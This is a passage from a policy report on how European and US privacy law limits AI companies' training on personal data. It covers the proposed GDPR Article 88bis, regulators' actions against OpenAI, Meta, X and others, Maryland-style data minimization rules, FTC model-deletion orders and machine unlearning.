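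How much Article 88bis changes depends on whether companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights. noyb claims that the text automatically treats a company's interest as overriding those rights. KIberblick says that companies would still have to weigh the two, because the new article relies on Article 6(1)(f), which requires it. KIberblick's reading is more plausible legally. But a regulator that wanted to stop a training run would have to explain why people's rights prevail even though legislators had expressly endorsed the practice, and many regulators would probably hesitate.

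### How Germany voted

Reports conflict on Germany's position. noyb reported that the Council approved the AI clause "with the support of Germany and other EU powerhouses". *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Neither article cites an official record of the vote.

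Both could be right, because the ambassadors were deciding on a 179-page text, not just the AI clause. Germany's main complaints were about other issues. KIberblick mentions weak protection of trade secrets, and Rudl mentions the cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment. Austria had also rejected an earlier version, partly over trade secrets, in a statement published by APA-OTS as *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026).

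noyb says that Germany wanted to go further than the Irish draft on AI training and limit people's rights to receive information from AI companies and to have false data corrected. Germany most likely supported Article 88bis but voted against the package that contained it. If so, its vote doesn't indicate that it would resist AI training in later negotiations.

### Parliament's part

Article 88bis is still a proposal, and talks with the Council have to wait for Parliament's position, expected in February 2027. Ströbele Romero reports that members tabled over 1,500 amendments. The two members leading Parliament's work on the proposal disagree about much more than the definition of research. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection. Aura Salla, a conservative who used to run Meta's EU affairs office, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and argues that Europe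 will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

In June, the campaign group Liberties wrote in its *Tech & Rights* that the Council was defending the GDPR's core protections and that Parliament was more willing to weaken them. The Council changed its mind in the autumn, so only Parliament could still remove the provision, though it may not want to.

### Who would gain?

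noyb argues that Article 88bis would mostly benefit companies that have been collecting Europeans' data for decades, such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Most European companies have neither that much data nor the capital to compete. Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, from the German group LobbyControl, attributes the threat to European data protection to a massive lobbying campaign by large technology firms, supported by Germany and Ireland. This is some evidence of who expects to gain, though companies of every size lobbied for clearer rules, and their reasons weren't all the same.

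Supporters reply that smaller developers need legitimate interest more than anyone, because they have no means of collecting consent. This is a good argument against a general consent requirement. If a platform had 300 million European users and a tenth of them agreed to AI training (both figures are invented), it could train on the posts of 30 million people. A start-up that scrapes forums would get almost nothing, because it has no accounts or inbox through which to ask the people who wrote the posts. A strict consent rule could therefore leave the largest platforms as the only companies in Europe with a lawful supply of personal text.

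It is a weaker argument for Article 88bis, because developers can already rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB accepted it in principle in 2024, and the Cologne court accepted it for public posts in 2025. The new article mainly gives start-ups more legal certainty. That has some value, since Meta can afford to defend its reading of the law in several countries at once, while a start-up may be unable to raise money if investors think its model is illegal.

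The article could let large platforms train on more data, as well as giving them more legal certainty. The existing balancing test is hardest to pass for friends-only posts and old chats, which almost no other companies have. If the article made it easier to train on these, Meta and Google could use data that start-ups can't scrape.

noyb probably overstates how free the platforms would be. The June draft kept an exception for cases where another law requires consent, and the EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires users' consent before anyone else stores or monitors their private communications. How far this protects messages that people received years ago is disputed. Old posts might also fail the compatibility test. These limits could protect a good deal of the most private material, but only if regulators enforce them and the final text leaves them in place.

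Another part of the Council's text, a new article on pseudonymisation that KIberblick also describes, may help smaller developers more. It would confirm that pseudonymised data are not personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people behind them. A start-up could then buy such a dataset and train on it without a legal ground under the GDPR. The platform that sold the dataset would remain bound by the law because it could still identify its users. However, the platform would decide whether to sell and at what price, and text is hard to pseudonymise well.

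Salla's position supports part of noyb's argument. She would prefer European companies to use European data, and wants to include the data in trade talks with the United States so that American companies at least have to pay for it. That would make little sense if she expected European start-ups to benefit most from looser rules.

Legislators could write the rule to favour smaller firms. Elsewhere in the package, the June draft would let public bodies charge very large companies more for reusing public-sector data, with the stated aim of protecting competition. For AI training, legislators could allow legitimate interest for public material and require consent for friends-only posts, messages and chats. Start-ups that rely on scraping would lose very little, though a start-up with a popular chatbot would also need its users' permission. As noyb and KIberblick describe it, Article 88bis treats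 all this material alike.

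## What have European enforcement actions changed?

Since March 2023, European regulators have banned two chatbots, taken a social network to court and pressed several companies to delay or scale back their plans for AI training. No European regulator is known to have made a leading developer remove personal data from a finished model, and a court overturned the only fine over ChatGPT's launch.

Whether an enforcement action limited concentration depends on what the company had to stop doing and for how long, whether any data was removed from a model, and whether the company's position weakened relative to its rivals.

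### Italy's case against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI cut off access from Italy for about four weeks. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's article *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the ban led OpenAI to add a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks.

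A ban kept OpenAI from doing business in one country for a month. The company did not have to retrain any models, and ChatGPT still took well over half of the chatbot market by the end of 2025.

The Garante kept investigating, and on 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had not identified a legal ground for training its models before it started processing people's data. It also found that OpenAI had told people too little, had no system for checking ages, had failed to report the bug and had not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. Neither penalty affected the models, so OpenAI could have complied with both and kept everything it had gained from the data.

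The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's fine against OpenAI in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The court's reasons, released in May, show that it considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante was the wrong regulator, and did not examine whether the training was lawful (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Garante had said in March that it couldn't assess an appeal before seeing the reasons, and no appeal has been publicly reported since.

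### How OpenAI's cases moved to Ireland

Under the GDPR, a company that operates across borders normally answers to one lead authority, the regulator of the country where it has its main EU establishment. This spares the company up to 30 parallel investigations, because the GDPR also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It also means that a foreign company can change who regulates it by opening an office. OpenAI's cases moved in five steps:

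1. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no establishment in Europe and therefore no lead authority. Every national regulator could act on behalf of people in its own country.
2. OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug. The Garante could still act, and it imposed its ban six days later. It opened formal proceedings in January 2024.
3. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment, which made the DPC the lead authority.
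4. Other national regulators with open cases sent their files to Dublin. The Garante sent only its files on continuing breaches and kept those on breaches it considered complete.
5. The Garante issued its fine nine months later. The court held that it should have handed over the whole case in February.

The court relied on a 2019 opinion in which the EDPB said that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a regulator has already adopted a final decision. The Garante argued that the opinion covered only continuing breaches, because the EDPB had written that the issue "mainly" concerned those. The court replied that "mainly" doesn't mean "only". It also objected that, under the Garante's distinction, a court would have to examine the substance of a case just to find out who was allowed to decide it.

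Legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga find this reasoning unpersuasive. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), they warn that it opens an enforcement gap during a product's launch and suggest the question may have to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

The court's rule is easy to apply, but it gives companies an obvious strategy. A developer can launch without a European office, open one when regulators start asking questions, and change regulators as long as the new one recognises the office before the old one reaches a final decision. OpenAI had 19 months between the ban and the fine. (The court made no finding about why OpenAI set up in Ireland when it did.)

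A national regulator can still act if the case affects only people in its own country, if urgent provisional measures are needed, or if the lead authority declines to handle the matter, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026). None of these exceptions applied to the Italian fine. ADVANT Nctm expects the Data Protection Commission (DPC) to take up the Garante's allegations. However, the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) names three new inquiries announced that year, and none is into OpenAI.

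The ruling matters beyond OpenAI because most of the large AI companies have their European base in Ireland. PPC Land (2026) attributes this partly to Irish corporate tax and names Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. X and LinkedIn also answer to the DPC. One regulator therefore usually decides whether Europe investigates the companies with the largest stores of first-party data. The DPC had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of about €29 million that year, and it also handles cases unrelated to AI, such as those about hospital records and security cameras in schools.

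Other regulators can object to a draft decision by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the matter if the two sides can't agree. In 2021 this led to a much larger fine on WhatsApp than the DPC had proposed. In January 2025 the EU's General Court confirmed that the EDPB can also order the DPC to widen an investigation. But other regulators can object only once there is a draft decision, so this check is of little use when the DPC opens no inquiry or spends years on one.

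Collecting the fines is also slow. The DPC has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, but noyb said in September 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of its fines against large companies, as PPC Land reports. Fines worth billions of euros were still under appeal.

### Meta's pause in Europe and Brazil

The longest interruption of AI training in Europe began in June 2024, when the DPC asked, but did not order, Meta to pause its plan to train on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. Meta agreed, and the DPC then asked the EDPB for its opinion on AI models. Meta started training in late May 2025, about eleven months later than planned.

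By then Meta had given users a longer notice period, a simpler objection form and the other safeguards the Cologne court considered. The DPC required a report on how well these safeguards worked, due after Meta completed a training run. It emphasised that it had "not approved or found compliant" the training itself.

Meta probably had more European text available in May 2025 than when the pause began eleven months earlier, because people kept posting. Some users objected or made their posts private, but Meta hasn't said how many. The changes also helped persuade the Cologne court not to block the training.

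Meta delayed its AI assistant in Europe, which Fortune (2024) attributed to the privacy authorities, and began a limited rollout there in March 2025. The delay gave competing chatbots a longer head start with European users, though it's hard to say how many people would have switched.

Brazil is a useful comparison because its data protection authority, the ANPD, used a formal order. On 2 July 2024 it told Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day Meta did not comply. Meta also withdrew its generative AI tools from Brazil. On 30 August the ANPD lifted the suspension after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out and leave out minors' data for the time being.

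The Brazilian order produced nearly the same concessions as the Irish request, in about two months. This doesn't show that formal orders work faster, because the DPC was also waiting for the EDPB to settle questions for the whole of Europe, and Meta could use the plan it was already working on in Ireland. In both places, Meta ended up training on most of the data it had wanted.

### X in court, and two unfinished inquiries

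X had already begun using Europeans' public posts to train Grok when Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied urgently to the High Court in August 2024 to stop it. According to William Fry, this was the DPC's first use of its power to ask the court for such a ban. X agreed to suspend the processing, and in September it agreed to keep to those terms permanently.

X's permanent undertaking covered only the European posts it had processed for Grok between 7 May and 1 August 2024. It's not publicly known whether X removed the influence of those posts from any model already trained on them. In April 2025 the DPC opened a full inquiry into the use of European users' public posts to develop Grok, which suggests that the undertaking had not settled the matter.

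That inquiry covers purpose limitation as well as the legal ground for training, so it could produce the first European decision on whether a platform may reuse old public posts to build a chatbot. But the DPC was still gathering information at the end of 2025, after several rounds of questions, and has not announced a decision since.

X has plenty of other text to train Grok on. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reported in June that Grok still trained on American users' posts by default.

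The inquiry into Google is older and narrower. The Data Protection Commission (2024) opened it in September 2024 to establish whether Google should have carried out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, before using Europeans' data to develop its PaLM 2 model. Google had already replaced PaLM 2 with Gemini by then. The commission's annual report doesn't list the case among the large inquiries that reached a key stage in 2025, and there has been no public outcome. Even if the commission finds against Google, it might only penalize the company for failing to assess a model it no longer relies on.

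### Training plans that changed before launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) does most of its work on AI before a product launches and outside any formal case. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC describes this supervision as a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox" that lets it influence a product's design before the company starts processing data. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that this supervision covered about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) counts 498 DPC engagements with multinational technology companies in 2025, on all subjects, and the DPC started 57% of them.

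Some of these engagements changed only what the company told people. In February 2025, OpenAI informed the DPC about ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks such as booking a restaurant table. The DPC asked for a technical demonstration and clearer warnings, and OpenAI launched the product in the EU that July.

In March 2025, LinkedIn told the DPC that it planned to start training its own generative models on European members' data in November. After the DPC raised concerns, LinkedIn reduced the types of data it would use and the period it would draw them from. It also strengthened its exclusion of under-18s and added filters for sensitive material, such as trade union content. These changes are close to what data minimization is supposed to achieve, but the DPC hasn't published how much data LinkedIn left out, so outsiders can't tell whether the reduction was large or small.

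The most significant and most recent concession came from X. *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (EconoTimes, November 2026) relayed a POLITICO report that X had trained on information its agent, Grok Bot, gathered about people other than the user, and had suspended this at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). An AI agent that a user connects to an email or messaging account can read years of correspondence, including messages from people who have never heard of the agent.

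On 4 December the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had planned to train models on private messages reached through agents or similar tools, and that all of them had now committed not to (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*, 2026). The DPC called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said that it breaks the GDPR, which is much firmer than anything it has said about public posts.

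These commitments matter more for concentration than a new privacy notice, because private messages are the data rivals are least able to copy. They may also treat Google and companies without an email service equally. An agent could have given such a company a way to learn from the mail that Google holds, but if the DPC applies the same reasoning to Gmail itself, neither company could train on that mail. However, the DPC didn't name the companies or publish the commitments, and it still has to check that the companies keep them. Article 88bis could also weaken the DPC's position if it becomes law.

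### Companies outside the Irish system

Regulators have been harsher with companies that have no lead authority. On 30 January 2025 the Garante blocked the Chinese developer DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and European law did not apply to it. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the ban was still in force in March 2026. It keeps DeepSeek's chatbot out of the Italian market, but DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so an Italian company can still run them on its own computers. The ban deprived DeepSeek of a group of users and their chats but did not reduce its capability.

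Clearview AI, a US company, scraped billions of photographs of faces from the web to build a search engine for police forces. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €95 million in total between 2022 and 2024, and several ordered it to delete Europeans' data. That total includes €5.2 million that the French regulator added because Clearview hadn't shown that it had complied with its order. No public record shows that any of the four has collected any of the money. Clearview has no European office or assets for them to seize. The privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025, accusing the company of ignoring the authorities.

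The Garante also fined Luka, the small US company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. The fine was mainly for running the chatbot without a valid legal ground or proper age checks. The Garante left the training of the model to a separate investigation.

Europe's apparent leniency toward large companies may partly reflect their willingness to cooperate. Meta and OpenAI negotiated with regulators, while DeepSeek and Clearview refused. Still, large companies have the resources to negotiate for a year, and the only company to face lasting exclusion from a national market is DeepSeek, a challenger to the American leaders.

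### The results compared

| Action | What stopped | For how long | Did data leave a model? | Effect against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: ChatGPT ban, 2023 | ChatGPT in Italy | About four weeks | No | No visible lasting loss |
| Italy: OpenAI fine, 2024 | Nothing | Annulled in 2026 | No | None |
| Ireland: Meta's pause, 2024–25 | Training on Europeans' public posts | About eleven months | No, training on them hadn't begun | Later start for Meta's assistant in Europe |
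| Brazil: Meta's suspension, 2024 | Training on Brazilians' data | About two months | No sign of it | Short delay |
| Ireland: X court action, 2024 | Use of about three months' processed posts | Permanently | Not publicly known | Probably small |
| Ireland: Google and X inquiries | Nothing so far | Still open, as far as is known | No | None so far |
| Ireland: LinkedIn, 2025 | Training on some planned data | No end date | No, LinkedIn left it out beforehand | Unknown, since the amount is secret |
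| Ireland: private messages, 2026 | Training on messages reached through agents | No end date | Not publicly known for X; others dropped their plans | Possibly significant, but too early to tell |
| Italy: DeepSeek ban, 2025 | DeepSeek's chatbot in Italy | In force in March 2026 | No | DeepSeek lost one national market |
| Four countries: Clearview fines, 2022–24 | Little, as far as is known | Unpaid, as far as is known | No proof of deletion | None visible |

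### Has enforcement vanished?

The Cross-Border Data Forum's article, subtitled "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors", contrasts European regulators' enforcement record with the large amount of guidance they have published on AI training. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also looked into ChatGPT in 2023, and the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate them. An official from one national regulator told the article's author that its decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear imminently, but it never appeared. By March 2026, no regulator other than the Garante had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. That same month, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over advertising.

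The same article also sets out the opposite case. Italy forced OpenAI to add an opt-out, Meta waited almost a year and returned with a different plan, and X gave up some of its data. None of these changes required a fine. A regulator that negotiates before launch can also change a product across Europe at once, whereas the Garante's ban covered only Italy and its fine for the launch came two years later.

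Both accounts are accurate, and which one matters more depends on the purpose of enforcement. Pressure has done a fair amount to give individuals more information and choice, but less to establish what the law forbids. The DPC's agreements with Meta and LinkedIn leave open whether their training is legal, so a competitor can't rely on them and a court can't test them. A start-up has to infer whether it may train on its users' posts from a few paragraphs in an annual report.

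Notices and opt-outs do little to limit concentration, because a platform's models are likely to perform worse only if it loses a whole category of data. The agreements on LinkedIn's archive and on private messages therefore do more to limit concentration than the €15 million fine would have done if it had been upheld.

The public record could understate the law's effect. Some companies may never propose a training plan because their lawyers expect the DPC to object, and nobody outside the company would know. But the December statement suggests that, eight years after the GDPR took effect, several global companies were prepared to train on private correspondence until the DPC intervened.

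### Capability or only time?

There is no public evidence that any of these actions made a leading company's models noticeably less capable. Meta's pause is the best test case because it was long and affected a huge archive. Even if the missing European posts had made up a tenth of Meta's training text (a hypothetical share), the corrected scaling law implies that losing them would have raised the average loss only slightly. The damage would probably have been concentrated in European slang, local knowledge and smaller languages, so European users would have noticed it more than Meta's competitors.

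Later events fit this. Meta resumed training on European posts in May 2025, and by April 2026 its best model was only about level with Anthropic's. This isn't a clean test, because Meta changed much else in that year. The posts may have helped somewhat, but they clearly didn't put Meta far ahead.

The DPC paused one source of data at one company for eleven months. Meta could go on training with scraped text, code, synthetic data and posts from the rest of the world, whereas a company that had to stop all training for that long would probably fall behind.

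A regulator would have to act against the model itself to take away capability that a company already has. Regulators can order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model, but none in Europe is known to have ordered the erasure of a leading general-purpose model.

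## Do US minimization laws and model deletion orders go further?

The United States has two tools that could go further than European enforcement has. Maryland ties its minimization rule to the product a customer asked for, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made several companies destroy algorithms they built from improperly obtained data. Both tools look less powerful against a company with a popular chatbot.

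### Rules tied to the privacy notice

Most state privacy laws let the company choose its purpose for collecting data. *Data Minimization's Substantive Turn* (Francis, 2025), a white paper from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a US think tank, counts 19 states that passed a general consumer privacy law between 2018 and 2024. Fourteen of them limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary" for the purposes the company has disclosed. The company needs consent to use data for an incompatible new purpose, or to use sensitive data at all.

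Legislators adapted this wording from the GDPR, but Francis warns against assuming it has the same effect. The state laws have no equivalent of the GDPR's legal grounds, so a company can generally pursue any purpose it discloses.

A chatbot company that wants to train on conversations can therefore say so in its privacy notice before it collects them. In Virginia, it may not have to rely on the notice. The Code of Virginia's *Limitations* section lets companies use data for "internal research to develop, improve, or repair products, services, or technology". Training the next version of a chatbot easily fits that description, though the company has to show that the processing is necessary and proportionate to the research.

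Some states now require the notice to be more specific. Since July 1, 2026, companies covered by Connecticut's law have had to state whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models, according to BCLP's *Connecticut quietly adds AI disclosure mandate to consumer privacy law*. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* reports a similar requirement in Vermont's new law. Outsiders should learn more about which companies train on what data, but under a disclosure-based rule, disclosing the training also helps make it lawful.

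### Maryland's rule applied to a chatbot

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act ties collection to the product. A company may collect only the personal data that are "reasonably necessary and proportionate" for providing or maintaining something specific that the consumer requested. A company can't widen that limit by rewriting its notice. The Act took effect on October 1, 2025, and lawyers generally read it as applying to processing from April 1, 2026. (The clause that sets the second date, in the Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 541*, mentions only the section on exceptions.)

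If a Maryland resident asks a chatbot to help plan a wedding, the company can lawfully collect the messages because it needs them to answer. Training on those messages is a later use, and for ordinary personal data the Act applies the same disclosure-based rule to later uses as most other states do. Francis concludes that the Act's stricter test applies only to collection. If the notice mentioned training from the start, the company can probably train on the wedding conversation.

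The rule would still stop the company from collecting extra data only for training, such as the user's contact list. Because the Act doesn't define "collecting", an attorney general might also argue that copying a conversation into a training set is a new act of collection. That argument would be weak, because the Act lists collecting and using as separate kinds of processing.

The Act is much stricter about sensitive data. A company may collect, process or share such data only where "strictly necessary" for the requested product, and the rule has no exception for consent. A chatbot has to read a question about the user's faith to answer it, but the company doesn't have to train on the exchange. It would apparently have to filter such conversations out of its training data, even if users agreed to their use. This is close to what Kak and Myers West want from a minimization rule.

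But the *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* treats health data as sensitive only if the company uses them to identify someone's health status. A conversation about insulin might not count as sensitive if the company never labels the user as diabetic.

The company could also try to redefine its product to include training. Francis points out that businesses decide what they offer, so they can bundle a service people want with data uses they don't. A company could advertise "an assistant that learns from every conversation" and argue that the customer requested the training. It could also show users a pop-up and treat a click as a request, and that request may not have to meet the Act's standard for consent. Large companies have more products to bundle, so this loophole would probably help them most.

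New York has addressed the same problem in a law protecting the data of 13- to 17-year-olds. Francis describes guidance from May 2025 in which the state's attorney general equates "requested" with what a reasonable user would expect. The attorney general also says companies can't get around the law simply by marketing tracking for personalised advertising as part of the core service. The law excludes research and development from the internal operations that need no consent, so a chatbot company would have difficulty training on New York teenagers' conversations without asking them first.

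Unlike Virginia's law, Maryland's has no exception for internal research to improve products. Its exceptions cover product recalls, repairs of technical errors, and internal operations that match consumers' expectations or are compatible with providing what they requested. A company might argue that AI training is such an internal operation, but it would have to prove that the exception applies.

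### Whose data fall outside the Act

Maryland's definition of personal data excludes publicly available information. Publicly available information includes government records and anything a company reasonably believes a consumer or widely distributed media lawfully made available to the public. It also includes information that someone passes on, if the consumer didn't restrict it to a specific audience.

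Most scraped text about people would qualify, including biographies, news stories and open forum posts. The public Facebook and Instagram posts that Meta waited eleven months to use in Europe would probably qualify too. Friends-only posts and private messages shouldn't, because their authors limited who could see them.

This division is in some ways better than the GDPR's for limiting concentration. The Act doesn't restrict a start-up from scraping the open web, but it does cover a platform's private archive. However, the platform also keeps its public posts and videos, and it can prevent outsiders from copying them.

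Vermont and Connecticut define public information more narrowly. According to FPF's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*, Vermont's exemption doesn't cover profiles of people that a website compiles and publishes, or inferences drawn from those profiles. This would affect people-search sites much more than an archive of web text.

Maryland's Act has three other limits that matter for AI companies:

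- It protects people only as consumers, and excludes anyone acting in a commercial or employment context. A programmer who rejects a coding agent's work at the office is outside the Act, although such reactions may be among the most useful training data.
- It exempts de-identified data, so a company that can reliably separate conversations from their authors may train on them freely.
- It mainly applies to companies that handled the data of at least 35,000 Maryland consumers in the previous year, or 10,000 if they earn more than 20% of their revenue from selling personal data.

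The size threshold exempts very small companies, which the GDPR's principles do not. But a chatbot start-up would exceed the threshold after signing up less than 1% of the state's population.

The Act may also make it harder for companies to buy data. If "collection" includes buying, a company that buys personal data isn't collecting it to provide something the person requested. Francis thinks the rule could block such purchases unless consent can override it. Google would still get conversations from its own users, but a start-up with few users couldn't buy someone else's.

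### States that considered Maryland's approach

No other state appears to have put Maryland's test into a general privacy law. Maine's Senate rejected a similar bill in 2024, and Vermont's governor vetoed one the same year. The law Vermont passed in June 2026, which takes effect in 2028, ties collection to disclosed purposes instead. In 2025, Maryland's own legislators considered a bill to return to the majority rule, but it failed.

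Connecticut has borrowed some of the wording but not the stricter limit. Since July 2026 its law has required collection to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the disclosed purpose, rather than to the requested product. Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in its *Privacy and Cybersecurity Client Alert*, doubts that this differs meaningfully from the old standard. Charfoos, Reed and Berkowitz (2026), in *New state privacy rules require businesses to assess high risk activities*, count four states with new general privacy laws in 2026 and describe the year's legislation as largely similar to earlier frameworks.

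Massachusetts is the state most likely to follow. Its Senate passed a privacy bill in September 2025, and its House passed another by 146 votes to 0 in June 2026, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). The House bill would bar companies from collecting more data than their products and services need, as GovTech's *Massachusetts House Approves Data Privacy Protections* (2026) reports. The two chambers still had to agree on one text. In mid-October, Suresh's *To maximize consumer protection, new data privacy law must include a right to sue* (2026) still described the law as a future one.

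California takes an approach between the two. Its regulations require a company's collection and use of data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to a disclosed purpose that consumers would reasonably expect, that is compatible with the context of collection, or that consumers have consented to. The regulator gives the example of a flashlight app, whose users wouldn't expect it to collect unrelated information.

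California's test applies to later use as well as collection, unlike Maryland's test for ordinary data. An email provider that trained a general-purpose chatbot on old messages would have trouble showing that its customers expected this. A chatbot company would have an easier case, especially if it disclosed the training prominently, because the regulations count the clarity of disclosures as one factor. Users' consent would be enough for either company.

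### Enforcement by the states

California's attorney general has used the state's purpose limitation rule against Healthline, a health information website, which agreed in 2025 to pay $1.55 million. Healthline had shared with advertisers the titles of articles people read, some of which suggested a diagnosis. The attorney general has also fined General Motors for sharing drivers' location and driving information, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Leapfrog California on Privacy Law* (2026). Both cases concern sharing data with other companies, so they are little guide to how the state would treat a company that trains on data it does not share.

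For violations up to April 1, 2027, the consumer protection division of Maryland's attorney general can give a company at least 60 days to correct the violation instead of suing. The division may consider the company's size and complexity when deciding whether to do so. A company can stop collecting data within 60 days, but removing data from a model would be much harder.

Bloomberg Government's *California No Longer Standard-Setter on Privacy* (2026) notes that a Massachusetts bill would let consumers enforce its rules by suing companies individually, which no state has allowed under a comprehensive privacy law. A company with a billion users might take the threat of those lawsuits more seriously than a threat from an attorney general with a small privacy team.

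### What a federal law could change

Congress came closest to a national minimization rule with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which passed a House committee in 2022 but never reached a floor vote. The bill would have let companies collect, process or transfer data only to provide a requested product or for one of 17 permitted purposes. It would have gone further than Maryland's Act by restricting the processing of ordinary as well as sensitive data.

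One permitted purpose was internal research to improve the product for which the company had collected the data. A chatbot company could probably have relied on this to train on its chats, but an email provider would have had a much weaker case for training a separate chatbot on its customers' mail. This distinction is close to what a law against concentration needs, because it limits a company's ability to use data from one market in another.

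Industry took the idea seriously. Francis cites two critics who said a 2024 successor bill contained a "hidden AI ban". CIPL observed in December 2025 that Congress had considered and rejected the stricter standard.

The 2022 bill would also have overridden most state privacy laws. An override matters more for Maryland than for most states because Maryland's test is the strictest. A federal law that combined an override with the majority's disclosure-based rule would replace that test with a much weaker one.

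### How a model deletion order works

The FTC has no general minimization law to enforce. It relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and on a law protecting the online privacy of children under 13. In 2021, Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, explained that deletion orders rest on the principle that a company shouldn't profit from data it collected illegally or from an algorithm it developed with that data. The same year, the Supreme Court ended the agency's main way of getting money back for consumers through the courts, which made other remedies more important.

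A typical order involves these steps:

1. The FTC investigates and alleges a violation, such as a false promise about how the company uses photos.
2. The company usually settles. The FTC or a court then approves an order.
3. The company identifies the data and everything it built from them. The Cambridge Analytica order covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data.
4. The company destroys this material by a deadline and confirms the deletion in writing. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its models.
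5. If the company disobeys, the government can seek a civil penalty for each violation.

| Case | What the company did | What it had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Harvested Facebook data through a personality quiz that falsely promised not to collect names | The data, and any algorithms or equations derived from them |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, face data taken without consent, and facial recognition models built with users' photos |
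| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The data, and any models or algorithms built with them |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The images, and any models or algorithms built with them |

None of these orders involved a large general-purpose model, and some had little effect on the companies. Cambridge Analytica had already gone bankrupt. Everalbum had closed its photo app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said that its newest facial recognition model didn't use the app's photos.

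The legal basis also limits the remedy. A company that openly tells users it will train on their chats hasn't deceived them, so the FTC would have to show that the training was unfair. That requires substantial harm that people couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by the training's benefits. Companies face more legal risk when they train on old archives. The FTC warned AI companies in February 2024 that quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of data they already held could be unfair or deceptive.

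The FTC was still using the remedy in January 2025, when it finalised an order requiring the location data broker Gravy Analytics to delete historic data and products built from them. But in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for a review of FTC orders that unduly burden AI innovation, and in December the agency set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. That order hadn't required deletion, but the decision suggests that the agency had become more reluctant to restrict AI products.

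### Tracing data and retraining a model

Every training example slightly changes many of a model's parameters, and later examples change them again, so nobody can identify the part of a language model that came from one person's emails. The FTC's wording avoids this problem because the agency only has to show that the company used the data, not how much the data affected the model.

That makes the order easier to apply, but its scope is harder to limit. A company may have used the first model to write synthetic text, grade another model's answers or train a smaller model. If "in whole or in part" covers all of these uses, an order could cover most of the company's later work. If it covers only the first model, the company can keep much of what it learned. Deletion also can't remove copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

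Retraining would be expensive, but it should cost less than building the original model, because the company would still have its chips, staff, code and remaining data, and wouldn't have to repeat its failed experiments. The delay could matter more than the money, because the leading companies are only a few months ahead. An order that took a company's best model out of use immediately could erase much of its lead, unless it had a replacement trained on other data. A 90-day deadline would give it time to prepare one.

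### What machine unlearning can remove

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of particular data without retraining the whole model. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact version in 2019. The developer divides the data into separate shards, trains a model on each and combines the models' answers. The developer can then remove the effect of one example by retraining only the model whose shard contained it.

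This works well for a few requests. With 20 equal shards, one deletion affects 5% of the training. But 100 deletions spread at random would affect 20 × (1 − 0.95^100), or about 19.9 of them, so the developer would have to retrain nearly everything. An order covering a whole group of users would have the same result. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which would seriously handicap a language model.

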